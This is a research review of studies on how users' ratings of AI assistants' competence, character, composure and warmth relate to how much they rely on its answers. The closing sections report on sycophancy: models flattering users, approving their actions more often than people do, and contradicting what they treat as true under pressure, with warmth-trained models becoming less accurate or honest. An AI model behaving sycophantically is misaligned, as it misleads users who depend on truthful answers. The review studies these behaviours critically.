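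### What chat logs show and hide

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for follow-up questions in saved conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of messages from 98,007 conversations. Each pair was an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some of the conversations were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, and users had shared them publicly. The others came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers use their chats.

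A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user responded to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Biswas and Lin divided these responses into three groups:

- *Accepting* means carrying on without visibly questioning the answer.
- *Checking* means asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- *Challenging* means disputing the answer or offering a correction.

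Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 percent of these pairs. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had rates above 70 percent. Conversations this sceptical made up 14.0 percent of those about technical help and 12.4 percent of those seeking information, but 5.2 percent of those about writing. Perhaps people notice errors in code more easily than flaws in writing because faulty code can fail to run. A study that compares users' ratings with how often they check should therefore account for topic. Otherwise, programmers who check often could create a correlation that has little to do with trust.

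Users challenged 34.6 percent of answers that followed one they had challenged, compared with 10.1 percent of answers that followed one they had accepted. Most of this difference arises because some conversations contain many more challenges than others. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, about three quarters of the difference remained. Only the other quarter could come from one bad answer making users suspicious of the next.

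Users who wanted to check an answer often had little information to help them. The assistants referred to research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9 percent of the answers, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address in the saved record, which may omit links that appeared on the screen. Still, many users who asked for a source were probably asking the same system that had made the claim.

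The labels are reasonably accurate, though the evidence is limited. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 92 percent of the "challenging" labels, 89 percent of the "checking" and 81 percent of the "accepting". Nobody repeated the review, and it doesn't measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

More seriously, "accepting" covers users who believed the answer, users who looked it up in another window, and users who doubted it but moved on. The data also leave out any answer that the user didn't reply to. If the man with the tax return had copied the wrong limit and closed the chat, his decision would not appear in the data, although a study of reliance needs to record such decisions. Biswas and Lin also didn't grade the answers, so a challenge could be a user catching an error or rejecting good advice. We can't calculate overreliance or underreliance from these data.

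A researcher could fill some of these gaps by recruiting people willing to share their chats. Participants would rate the assistant first, then use it as usual for a week or two. The researcher would grade a sample of the answers and ask participants a few days later what they had done with each one. Participants may misremember, but the researcher could sometimes check a document, such as a tax return.

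## Testing which dimension predicts reliance

Knowing how well any rating predicts reliance helps in judging which dimension predicts it best. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and was wrong about four. For each claim, people chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. Afterwards they rated the system on ten statements about trust.

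Trust correlated at .425 with how often people used the verdicts, so it accounted for about 18 percent of the variance. Trust totals could range from 10 to 50, and the regression slope of 0.91 appears to mean that each extra point went with 0.91 percentage points more use. If so, someone who scored ten points higher would have used less than one extra verdict out of eight. A person's trust score would therefore not help much in predicting how often that person used the verdicts.

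The true relationship could be stronger, since eight decisions give only a rough measure of how readily someone follows an AI. It could also be weaker, because four of the ten statements are about reliance itself, such as feeling comfortable acting on the system's information, and people answered them just after deciding whether to act on it. A later version of the study, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), describes the scale as essentially measuring "subjective reliance". The other six statements cover competence, honesty and good intentions, with two on each. The analysis combined all ten, so it can't show which of these mattered.

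Some of the study's figures also contradict each other. Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation between trust and use of the verdicts in each of the three groups, which saw different explanations (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Average trust and average use were almost the same across the groups, so the overall correlation of +.425 can't also be right. The three negative figures average −.29, which is the correlation reported between trust and use of the evidence documents that people could open. Perhaps the group figures belong to that result and were put in the wrong sentence. The +.425 could then still be right, but someone needs to check the data.

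A positive relationship is at least plausible. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) also reports that people's trust in an AI system was broadly in line with how often they followed its advice.

### Asking for advice and using it

Reliance also depends on how much people trust their own judgment, since they can use it instead of the assistant's. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a dinner party and a camping trip. Before each one, people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then press a button to see a plan by ChatGPT, and did so for 81 percent of the events.

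In a logistic regression, confidence in the AI had a coefficient of 1.64 for asking, and self-confidence had one of −1.68. These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so one standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5 (e to the power 1.64). A person with an even chance of asking would have had an 84 percent chance with that much more confidence in the AI, and a 16 percent chance with that much more self-confidence. A study that measures only opinions of the assistant therefore leaves out self-confidence, which may be just as strong a predictor.

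Confidence seemed to matter much less once people had the advice in front of them. Colombatto and colleagues measured use by how similar each person's plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. One standard deviation more confidence in the AI raised the similarity by 0.02, and one standard deviation more self-confidence lowered it by 0.03. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny, given that more than half of these plans scored above 0.80. Part of the reason may be that people with little confidence in the AI seldom asked for its advice, so few of them were in this analysis. But people who can read a plan can also judge it directly, so they have less need to rely on their opinion of whoever wrote it.

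A second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's advice or not. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Using an assistant can therefore improve its ratings, which may explain some of the correlation in the fact-checking study, where people gave their ratings at the end.

### Experiments on competence

An experimenter can change what users believe about an assistant's competence and see whether they rely on it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate. Bailey and colleagues similarly found in a meta-analysis that people gave more weight to advice when the adviser's description suggested good quality. However, much of this research used fixed formats, such as a choice between two options, whereas people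 in a conversation have many more ways to form an opinion of an adviser.

*Source Credibility and Chatbots* (Schmidt, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In three experiments, a chatbot told people a mixture of true and false information, and they then marked statements as true or false. The chatbot later corrected the false information, and they took a second test. The first experiment varied what people heard about the chatbot's accuracy and training. Both affected how often people believed it, as did a history of errors in the third experiment. People believed much of the misinformation, and the chatbot was more effective when it was more credible.

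Schmidt describes the first experiment as varying trust and expertise, but both seem to bear on competence in McCroskey's terms. The information about trust was apparently the chatbot's stated accuracy, and the information about expertise was its training. The experiment therefore shows in two ways that perceived competence affects belief. It can't show whether competence matters more than character, because no participants were told that the chatbot was dishonest or served someone else's interests. People might also be more careful about acting on a statement than about marking it as true, which has no consequences.

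Calling an assistant a specialist does not always change what users think of it. In *The Trustworthiness of Voice Assistants in the Context of Healthcare*, Wienrich and colleagues (2021) had 40 people, nearly all students, answer a voice assistant's questions about their sexual health. Half of them read and heard that it was a specialist tool, and half that it was a general one. The specialist was rated 3.21 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the generalist 2.63, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .051). The specialist label was meant to make the assistant seem more expert, but the people who received it did not rate the assistant's expertise significantly higher.

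The researchers then regrouped people by how expert they thought the assistant was, regardless of the label they had heard, and the difference in trustworthiness became significant. But regrouping gave up the main advantage of an experiment, because people who simply liked the assistant could have rated it as both more expert and more trustworthy. The original comparison is more informative, even if it is uncertain. The study would have needed about 80 people to have a good chance of a clear result with an effect of that size. It also didn't measure reliance, although the researchers could have counted how many of the intimate questions people refused to answer.

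### Experiments on character

There is less evidence about character, and it tends to concern shared values or moral authority instead of honesty. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their values. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then gave each person eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation, with replies from three advisers.

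Take a participant whose questionnaire put caring for others above achievement. One adviser told her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares. Another also told her to go, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, since looking after a friendship also means not overextending herself. People chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision:

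| Adviser | Recommends the option the user's values favour | Argues from the user's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, because it shows care | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Party, for her reputation | Yes | No | 29% |
| Home, to protect the friendship | No | Yes | 40% |

The third adviser, which argued from people's values but recommended the other option, was the most popular. This does not establish that people care more about an adviser's values than about its decisions. Only the first two rows differ in values alone, and the difference between them was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. People may have preferred the third adviser because they wanted to hear the other side from someone sympathetic. A fourth adviser that disagreed with the user on both the decision and the values would have helped to test this. Without one, it is unclear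 whether shared values matter more when the adviser recommends the less expected option.

The preference also weakened when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. As the AI's role grew, people more often chose none of the three advisers, from 12 percent of cases when they would only consult it to 27 percent when it would draft a message and 38 percent when it would act for them. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. Sharing a person's values is also only part of what McCroskey meant by character, since an adviser with the same priorities may still lie.

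Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, measured the influence of advice. In May 2023 they asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, all 1,269 people in the analysis read advice for or against pushing, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The wording was the same for both.

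People who followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than followers of the moral adviser gave theirs (2.79 against 3.19 out of 6 when the advice included an argument, and 2.29 against 2.83 when it did not). Yet both advisers had a large influence:

| Adviser | Would push, if advised to | Would push, if advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
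| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the advisers, but they tested the advice for pushing and the advice against it separately, which makes a difference in overall influence harder to detect. Averaged over both versions, the moral adviser moved judgments by 58 points and ChatGPT by about 49, a gap of borderline significance with this many people. Moral authority may therefore have had some effect, though much less than the advice itself. The authority ratings are also hard to interpret because they come only from people who had followed the advice, and they may reflect knowledge of ethics as much as goodness.

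Pitts and Motamedi did survey students about ability, integrity and benevolence, but they measured intentions rather than behavior. Users' judgments of an assistant's character may strongly affect what they do, and these studies would not have shown it.

### When ratings and behaviour part

Two studies seem to suggest that ratings can change a lot while behaviour stays the same. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The winner's choice was binding. Some people first discussed the decision in a live chat, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, and others didn't discuss it with anyone.

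| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

The difference in trustworthiness was large (0.92 standard deviations), but none of the differences in donations was significant. The true difference in donations between the AI and human groups could be anything from about £8 less to £3 more.

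This is good evidence that replacing a human adviser with a more trusted AI doesn't necessarily change how much people give. It is weaker evidence about whether trust affects reliance, because the AI and human advisers gave nearly the same advice. When they named a sum, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. Even if people had followed the AI's advice exactly and ignored half of the human advice, the average amounts given might have differed by only a few pounds.

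The average donation can also stay the same when people move toward the advice from opposite sides. Suppose one person plans to give £27 and another £47, and an adviser suggests £37 to both. If each moves halfway, they give £32 and £42. Their average is still £37, although the weight of advice is 0.5 for both. Maier and colleagues recorded what people in the advice groups planned to give before the chat, and the adviser named a sum in 142 of the 294 conversations, so they could calculate the weight of advice for about half of the conversations and compare it with each person's trust rating.

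Trust and influence seem to have been only loosely related. The correlation between people's trust in the adviser and how much they said the adviser had changed their mind was .42 for human advisers and .17 for the AI. The gap between these correlations may be due to chance, since it was one of 45 differences the researchers tested. Many people may also have had little need for advice, because the sum they first had in mind predicted their final donation very well. The AI also tended to go along with them. When asked directly, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested much smaller sums.

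The trust score averages ratings of four statements: that the adviser was honest, that it was competent, that it was loyal and that it consistently gave its best answer. So even a clear link between this score and donations would not have shown whether competence or character was responsible.

The other case concerns disclosure. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice*, gave people advice by ChatGPT-3.5 and told only some of them that an AI had written it. In two of the experiments, the advice was about personal goals such as saving money or quitting smoking:

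| Experiment | People | Author's competence, AI not disclosed | Author's competence, AI disclosed | Intention to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants chose the goal | 501 | 5.67 | 5.24 | No significant difference |
| Researchers assigned the goal | 800 | 5.62 | 5.32 | No significant difference |

People may follow advice whatever they think of its author's competence, or the experiments may have missed a small effect. The drop in perceived competence was modest, so any resulting change in intentions should be even smaller. If perceived competence affects intentions as strongly as trust was related to behaviour in the fact-checking study, the drop of 0.39 standard deviations in the first experiment would lower intentions by 0.39 × 0.425, or about 0.17 standard deviations. In the second experiment, intentions would fall by about 0.12. Each experiment would have detected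 such a fall less than half of the time, and both would have missed it about one time in three. Böhm and colleagues' own tests of whether the effect was negligible were also inconclusive. They did not check whether anyone later saved money or stopped smoking.

People's opinion of the author did seem to matter when they chose an adviser before seeing any advice. In another of the experiments, 1,004 people read two texts on fake news, one by an AI and one by a human expert, and rated the AI's higher on average. They then chose whether an AI or a human expert should advise them on a different problem. Among people who had learned which text the AI had written, 32 percent chose the AI, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Similarly, in the event-planning study, confidence in the AI strongly predicted asking for its plan but only weakly predicted copying it.

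Disclosure may sometimes affect opinions of the advice as well. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the difference was smaller when they knew ChatGPT had written the AI advice. Ratings of the text showed no such effect in the experiments by Böhm and colleagues.

### How to compare the dimensions fairly

None of these studies uses competence, character, goodwill and composure together to predict what users do with a language model's advice. The closest evidence supports only the conclusion that users rely more on an assistant, or believe it more, when they think it is competent. It is still unclear whether character matters less. In a 1972 study, character predicted more than competence did, but participants were rating politicians and reported only what they would do.

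A fair comparison of competence and character needs tasks where both could affect reliance. Someone who asks an assistant for the boiling point of ethanol has little reason to question its honesty, but someone who asks which laptop to buy has good reason to if a shop might be paying for the answer. A study that uses only factual questions could find that competence predicts reliance and character does not, simply because participants had little reason to think about honesty. It would be best to include both kinds of question and report the results for each.

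Competence and character ratings will probably overlap. In the donation experiment, ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and rationality correlated at .80. In the event-planning study, confidence in the AI's information and confidence in working with it correlated at .77, so Colombatto and colleagues merged them. Merging is sensible when a researcher needs one overall rating, but to compare how well competence and character predict reliance, the researcher has to keep them separate and enter both in the same regression.

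Suppose competence correlates at .42 with reliance and character at .36, and they correlate at .70 with each other. In a regression of reliance on both, the standardized coefficients are 0.33 for competence and 0.13 for character, and together they explain 18.5 percent of the variance. Dropping competence lowers this by 5.5 percentage points and dropping character lowers it by 0.9, so the two share the other 12.1 points. A paper should report these figures for all four dimensions, along with the simple correlations.

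With 200 users, the coefficient for competence in this example is statistically significant and the one for character is not. Many papers would conclude that competence matters more. But the right test is of the difference between the two coefficients, which is 0.20. For standardised ratings, its standard error is roughly

√(2 × (1 − R²) / ((1 − r₁₂) × n))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two ratings and n is the number of users. This gives 0.165, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.12 and 0.52. It would take about 1,100 users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20. None of the studies above that relate ratings to behaviour is nearly that large.

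An experiment can separate competence from character more cleanly. It could use the four assistants described earlier, which differ in whether they make factual mistakes and whether they hide that a shop pays them. Users first need a block of questions in which they can discover these faults. In a second block, all four assistants should give identical advice, because if the less competent ones kept making mistakes, users might reject their answers after spotting the errors, whatever they thought of the assistants.

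The two faults also have to be comparable in size. If the mistakes are glaring and the payment is trivial, competence will win because of the researcher's choice of faults. Ratings collected between the two blocks show how much each fault changed users' opinions. They will probably show some spillover as well, since an assistant that gives wrong answers may also strike people as dishonest. Here is an invented result:

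| Fault | Change in competence rating | Change in character rating | Change in advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual mistakes | −2.0 | −1.0 | −25 percentage points |
| Hidden payments | −0.5 | −2.0 | −15 percentage points |

Let c be the effect of one point of competence on acceptance and h the effect of one point of character. Then

2.0c + 1.0h = 25

0.5c + 2.0h = 15

The solution is c = 10 and h = 5, so losing a point of competence reduces acceptance twice as much as losing a point of character. Dividing each fall in acceptance by the fall in the rating that the fault was meant to change would have given 12.5 and 7.5, which overstates both effects and makes them look more alike. Solving for both effects together, which economists call instrumental variables estimation, assumes that the faults affect acceptance only through the two ratings. If hidden payments also make users think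 that the assistant doesn't care about them, the estimate for character will include some of the effect of goodwill. Including goodwill as a third rating would require at least one more manipulation, such as an assistant that ignores what users say about their needs.

It may turn out that neither dimension is more important because users need both. Suppose they accept this much advice from the four assistants:

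| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 80% | 45% |
| Incompetent | 45% | 40% |

Honesty raises acceptance by 35 points if the assistant is competent but by only 5 if it isn't. Competence likewise raises acceptance by 35 points if the assistant is honest and by 5 if it isn't. A regression that only adds up the effects of the two ratings would show that they are equally important, but not that each has a larger effect when the other is present. This pattern would fit Aristotle's account, in which either ignorance or bad character is enough to make a speaker give bad advice. Researchers can test for it by adding the product of the two ratings to the regression or by comparing the four groups directly.

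The study should measure what users do, counting their responses to right and wrong advice separately. A dimension that raises acceptance of both equally makes users more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. The study should also let users decide whether to consult the assistant on some questions and show everyone its advice on the others. If competence and character affect whom people ask more than what they do with the answer, a study that shows everyone the advice will underestimate the effects of both. Users should also rate their confidence in their own answers, because someone may reject advice from an assistant she thinks is expert and honest because she already knows the answer.

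## How confident, warm or flattering wording changes ratings

An assistant can give the same answer confidently, nervously, warmly or with a compliment to the user. If users' ratings change while the answers stay the same, the ratings partly measure wording. Wording may also change how much people rely on the answers, though not necessarily in the same way it changes their ratings.

### Composure without nerves

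The composure items (composed, calm, relaxed and poised) describe how well a speaker seems to control their nerves. An assistant has no nerves to control, so users can judge only how calm it sounds. In text, the nearest cues are confident wording, fluent sentences and few hedges such as "I'm not sure". In speech, a steady pace and few hesitations would probably sound calm too.

Most of these cues also suggest competence. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on overreliance, list citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing among the ways models imitate experts. A confident answer may therefore raise an assistant's competence rating without making it seem any calmer. Uncertainty can also be calm, as when a doctor tells a patient that she doesn't know what is causing a rash. A researcher who wants to separate the two needs four versions of each answer:

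| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | The limit is 3,000. | I'm not sure, but I think the limit is 3,000. |
| Nervous | The limit is 3,000, okay? Please, please don't get this wrong! | Oh dear, I'm really not sure. Maybe 3,000? |

If certainty changes only the competence ratings and nervousness changes only the composure ratings, users can tell certainty and nervousness apart. Many studies would compare only two versions that differ in both, so they couldn't separate the two effects. The test is easier with a voice assistant, because the researcher can record the same words once at a steady pace and once with pauses.

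An experiment on chatbot personality comes close to testing composure. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) had GPT-4 answer questions about landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film, then rewrite the answers to sound high or low in one of five personality traits. One trait was neuroticism, and they note that people low in neuroticism tend to be composed. Each of the 190 participants saw screenshots for a single trait and rated from 1 to 7 how believable, accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and complete the information was.

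| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

The differences were significant for every trait except openness, although those for neuroticism (p = .015) and extraversion (p = .031) would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing five traits. A regression on people's ratings of each chatbot's neuroticism gave stronger evidence, but both ratings in the regression came from the same people, one straight after the other.

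The neurotic answers added "okay?" and "right?" to sentences and expressed worry about each step of the recipe, so they sounded both nervous and unsure, like the bottom right version in the table of four. Participants rated how neurotic each chatbot seemed, but they rated the credibility of the information, not of the chatbot. The result therefore doesn't establish that users find an assistant more credible because it seems calm. The large difference for conscientiousness isn't purely an effect of wording, because the conscientious answers contained more information, such as exact timings and alternative ingredients.

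People thought GPT-4's original answers were even less neurotic than versions rewritten to sound calm. This makes it more likely that composure ratings will vary little between ordinary assistants, so a study will need a deliberately nervous version.

Byeon and colleagues recommend that chatbots avoid language that suggests uncertainty or concern. Doing so would probably raise credibility ratings, but for wrong answers as well as right ones.

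### What hedges do to trust and reliance

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured both ratings and behaviour. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up online. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight questions correctly. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). They placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

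| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers that were right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Beliefs about its trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Desire to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

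First-person hedges significantly changed every measure in the table except beliefs about trustworthiness. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect when Kim and colleagues compared whole groups.

Of these measures, the beliefs about trustworthiness are closest to McCroskey's scales, since they cover ability, benevolence and integrity. First-person hedges probably changed that rating by between −0.22 and +0.14 points, so a researcher who had used only it would have missed the change in what people did. The rating may have stayed about the same because people thought an assistant that admits doubt was less able but more honest, and the two judgements cancelled out in the average. Separate scores for competence and character would show whether this happened. The rating was also surprisingly high for a system that was wrong half the time.

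Random hedges helped people, probably by making them check the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong, people accepted 56 percent of its unhedged answers and 48 percent of those with a first-person hedge. When it was right, they rejected 8 percent of the unhedged answers and 11 percent of the hedged ones. They reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers, compared with 23 percent of the others, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one.

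Whether random hedges help overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In this experiment, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If people reacted in the same way to an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time, a random hedge would change their accuracy by

0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −1.9 points

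By these figures, hedging at random helps only if the assistant is right less than about 74 percent of the time. That threshold is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis, but an accurate assistant has to be more selective about when it hedges.

People also disagreed about what the hedges meant. Most of those who saw them thought the system could not find a clear answer. A few thought it was protecting itself from blame or trying to seem thoughtful. The same hedge could therefore raise one user's honesty rating and lower another's.

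### What users think the model knows

Hedges are most useful on answers that are likely to be wrong, and a language model's probabilities give some indication of which answers those are. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text of the answer.

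*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations of their answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues compared the two using a statistic called AUC, which is the probability that confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of .50 and perfect judgement gives 1.

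| Model | Answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | .75 | .59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | .75 | .60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | .78 | .59 |

Users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, though the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

They also measured a calibration gap, which is how far confidence differs from accuracy. If people give a group of answers an 80 percent chance of being right and only half of them are, the error is 30 points. The average error across groups was about 29 points for users of GPT-3.5, far higher than the model's own. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

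Users were mostly overconfident in the multiple-choice answers, but this may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were therefore probably wrong more often than people had learned to expect, and estimates that were far too high here might have been about right for everyday questions. This explanation doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, because someone can be too optimistic about every answer and still give higher estimates to the right ones.

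In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and those with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" about 9. People were more confident in answers that were longer or sounded surer. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since AUC was .54 for the long explanations and .57 for the shortest. Word count had no such effect on credibility in the personality experiment, perhaps because Byeon and colleagues limited every answer to half a page. Researchers who compare two styles should still keep the length the same, or they may mistake an effect of length for an effect of style.

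To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for answers where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed. An assistant that always hedged this way might narrow them further, because users could learn that its hedges were informative. In the experiment, the hedges people saw were unrelated to the model's confidence.

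Better estimates didn't lead to more right answers, however. People who doubted an answer to a difficult physics question usually couldn't work out the right one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet, and their accuracy did improve. A study that measures only final answers may therefore miss an improvement in users' judgement if users can't act on their doubts.

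*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, and that people relied too much on wrong answers as a result. Even an assistant that reported its confidence honestly would make mistakes, because its confidence is an imperfect guide to whether it is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that AUC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was mostly between .70 and .85 for realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model with an error rate of 25 percent could cut that to 5 percent only by discarding more than half of its right answers.

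Suppose this model hedged instead of discarding answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 would be right and 25 wrong. To keep errors to 5 percent of its confident answers, it would have to hedge on about 23 wrong answers and at least 38 right ones. Most hedged answers would be right, so a user who rejected all of them would lose more than she gained. She could still use the hedges to decide which answers to check, since about 38 percent of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 5 percent of the others.

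### Warmth and accuracy

A warm tone can raise other ratings besides goodwill. The warm chatbot that Shang and colleagues tested also scored higher on the scale that includes "competent" and "honest". In the personality experiment, people found the information more credible when the chatbot sounded agreeable, although the disagreeable version was dismissive as well as cool.

Higher ratings for warmth are a problem if warm assistants are less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations that users had made public, making them sound warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned the five models, training them further to produce replies like these.

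The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. This is below the "10 to 30" points in the paper's abstract, though some models and conditions showed larger increases. The average gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

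Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so the warm models' extra errors seemed to come from the warmth. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

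Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagreed. They argued that the comparison needed models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They fine-tuned three models, one of which the earlier study had also used, on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows:

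| Test | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

The models' accuracy fell by about the same amount with or without the warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and tests made up of single questions.

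Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which may have damaged the models enough to hide a smaller effect of warmth. The original replies may also have contained more mistakes than cold rewrites by a newer model. A fairer test would be to train the same models on the original, warm and cold replies, using the same amount of data each time.

Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests. One version was always warm, while the other matched its tone to the topic, such as direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Even the always-warm version lost at most two points on common misconceptions, so warmth needn't make a model less accurate.

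It may still make a model less honest. One of the tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models scored lowest when they were always warm. But the test has only 125 questions, so Qwen's nine-point drop could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a neutral version on these examples, and in their first experiment the warm models did better on MASK than the neutral ones. So constant warmth plausibly lowers scores, but these results don't prove it.

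Raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study confirmed that the warm models sounded warmer, but neither team reports ratings of the models' competence, character or goodwill. Together with the rating studies, the two teams' results raise the possibility that training could improve an assistant's character and goodwill ratings while making its answers less accurate or less honest. To test this directly, a researcher would have to measure both ratings and errors for the same models.

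### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It differs from warmth, since an assistant can disagree kindly or agree in a flat tone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. For example, if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60.

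The same review describes how ratings can encourage this. In work begun in 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that responses matching a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings, and that training a model to earn such ratings could make it less truthful. Training an assistant to score well on goodwill might cause the same problem. An assistant that takes the user's side in a quarrel can easily earn high ratings for "understanding" and "has my interests at heart", and a user who believes the flattery has no reason to rate the assistant lower on honesty.

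Flattery remained common in newer models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. Of these, 390 tested whether the model would flatter the user or give in, and the other 110 tested whether it would give support the user deserved. The models were often sycophantic but rarely withheld deserved support, and seven of the eight did so in at most 5.5 percent of cases.

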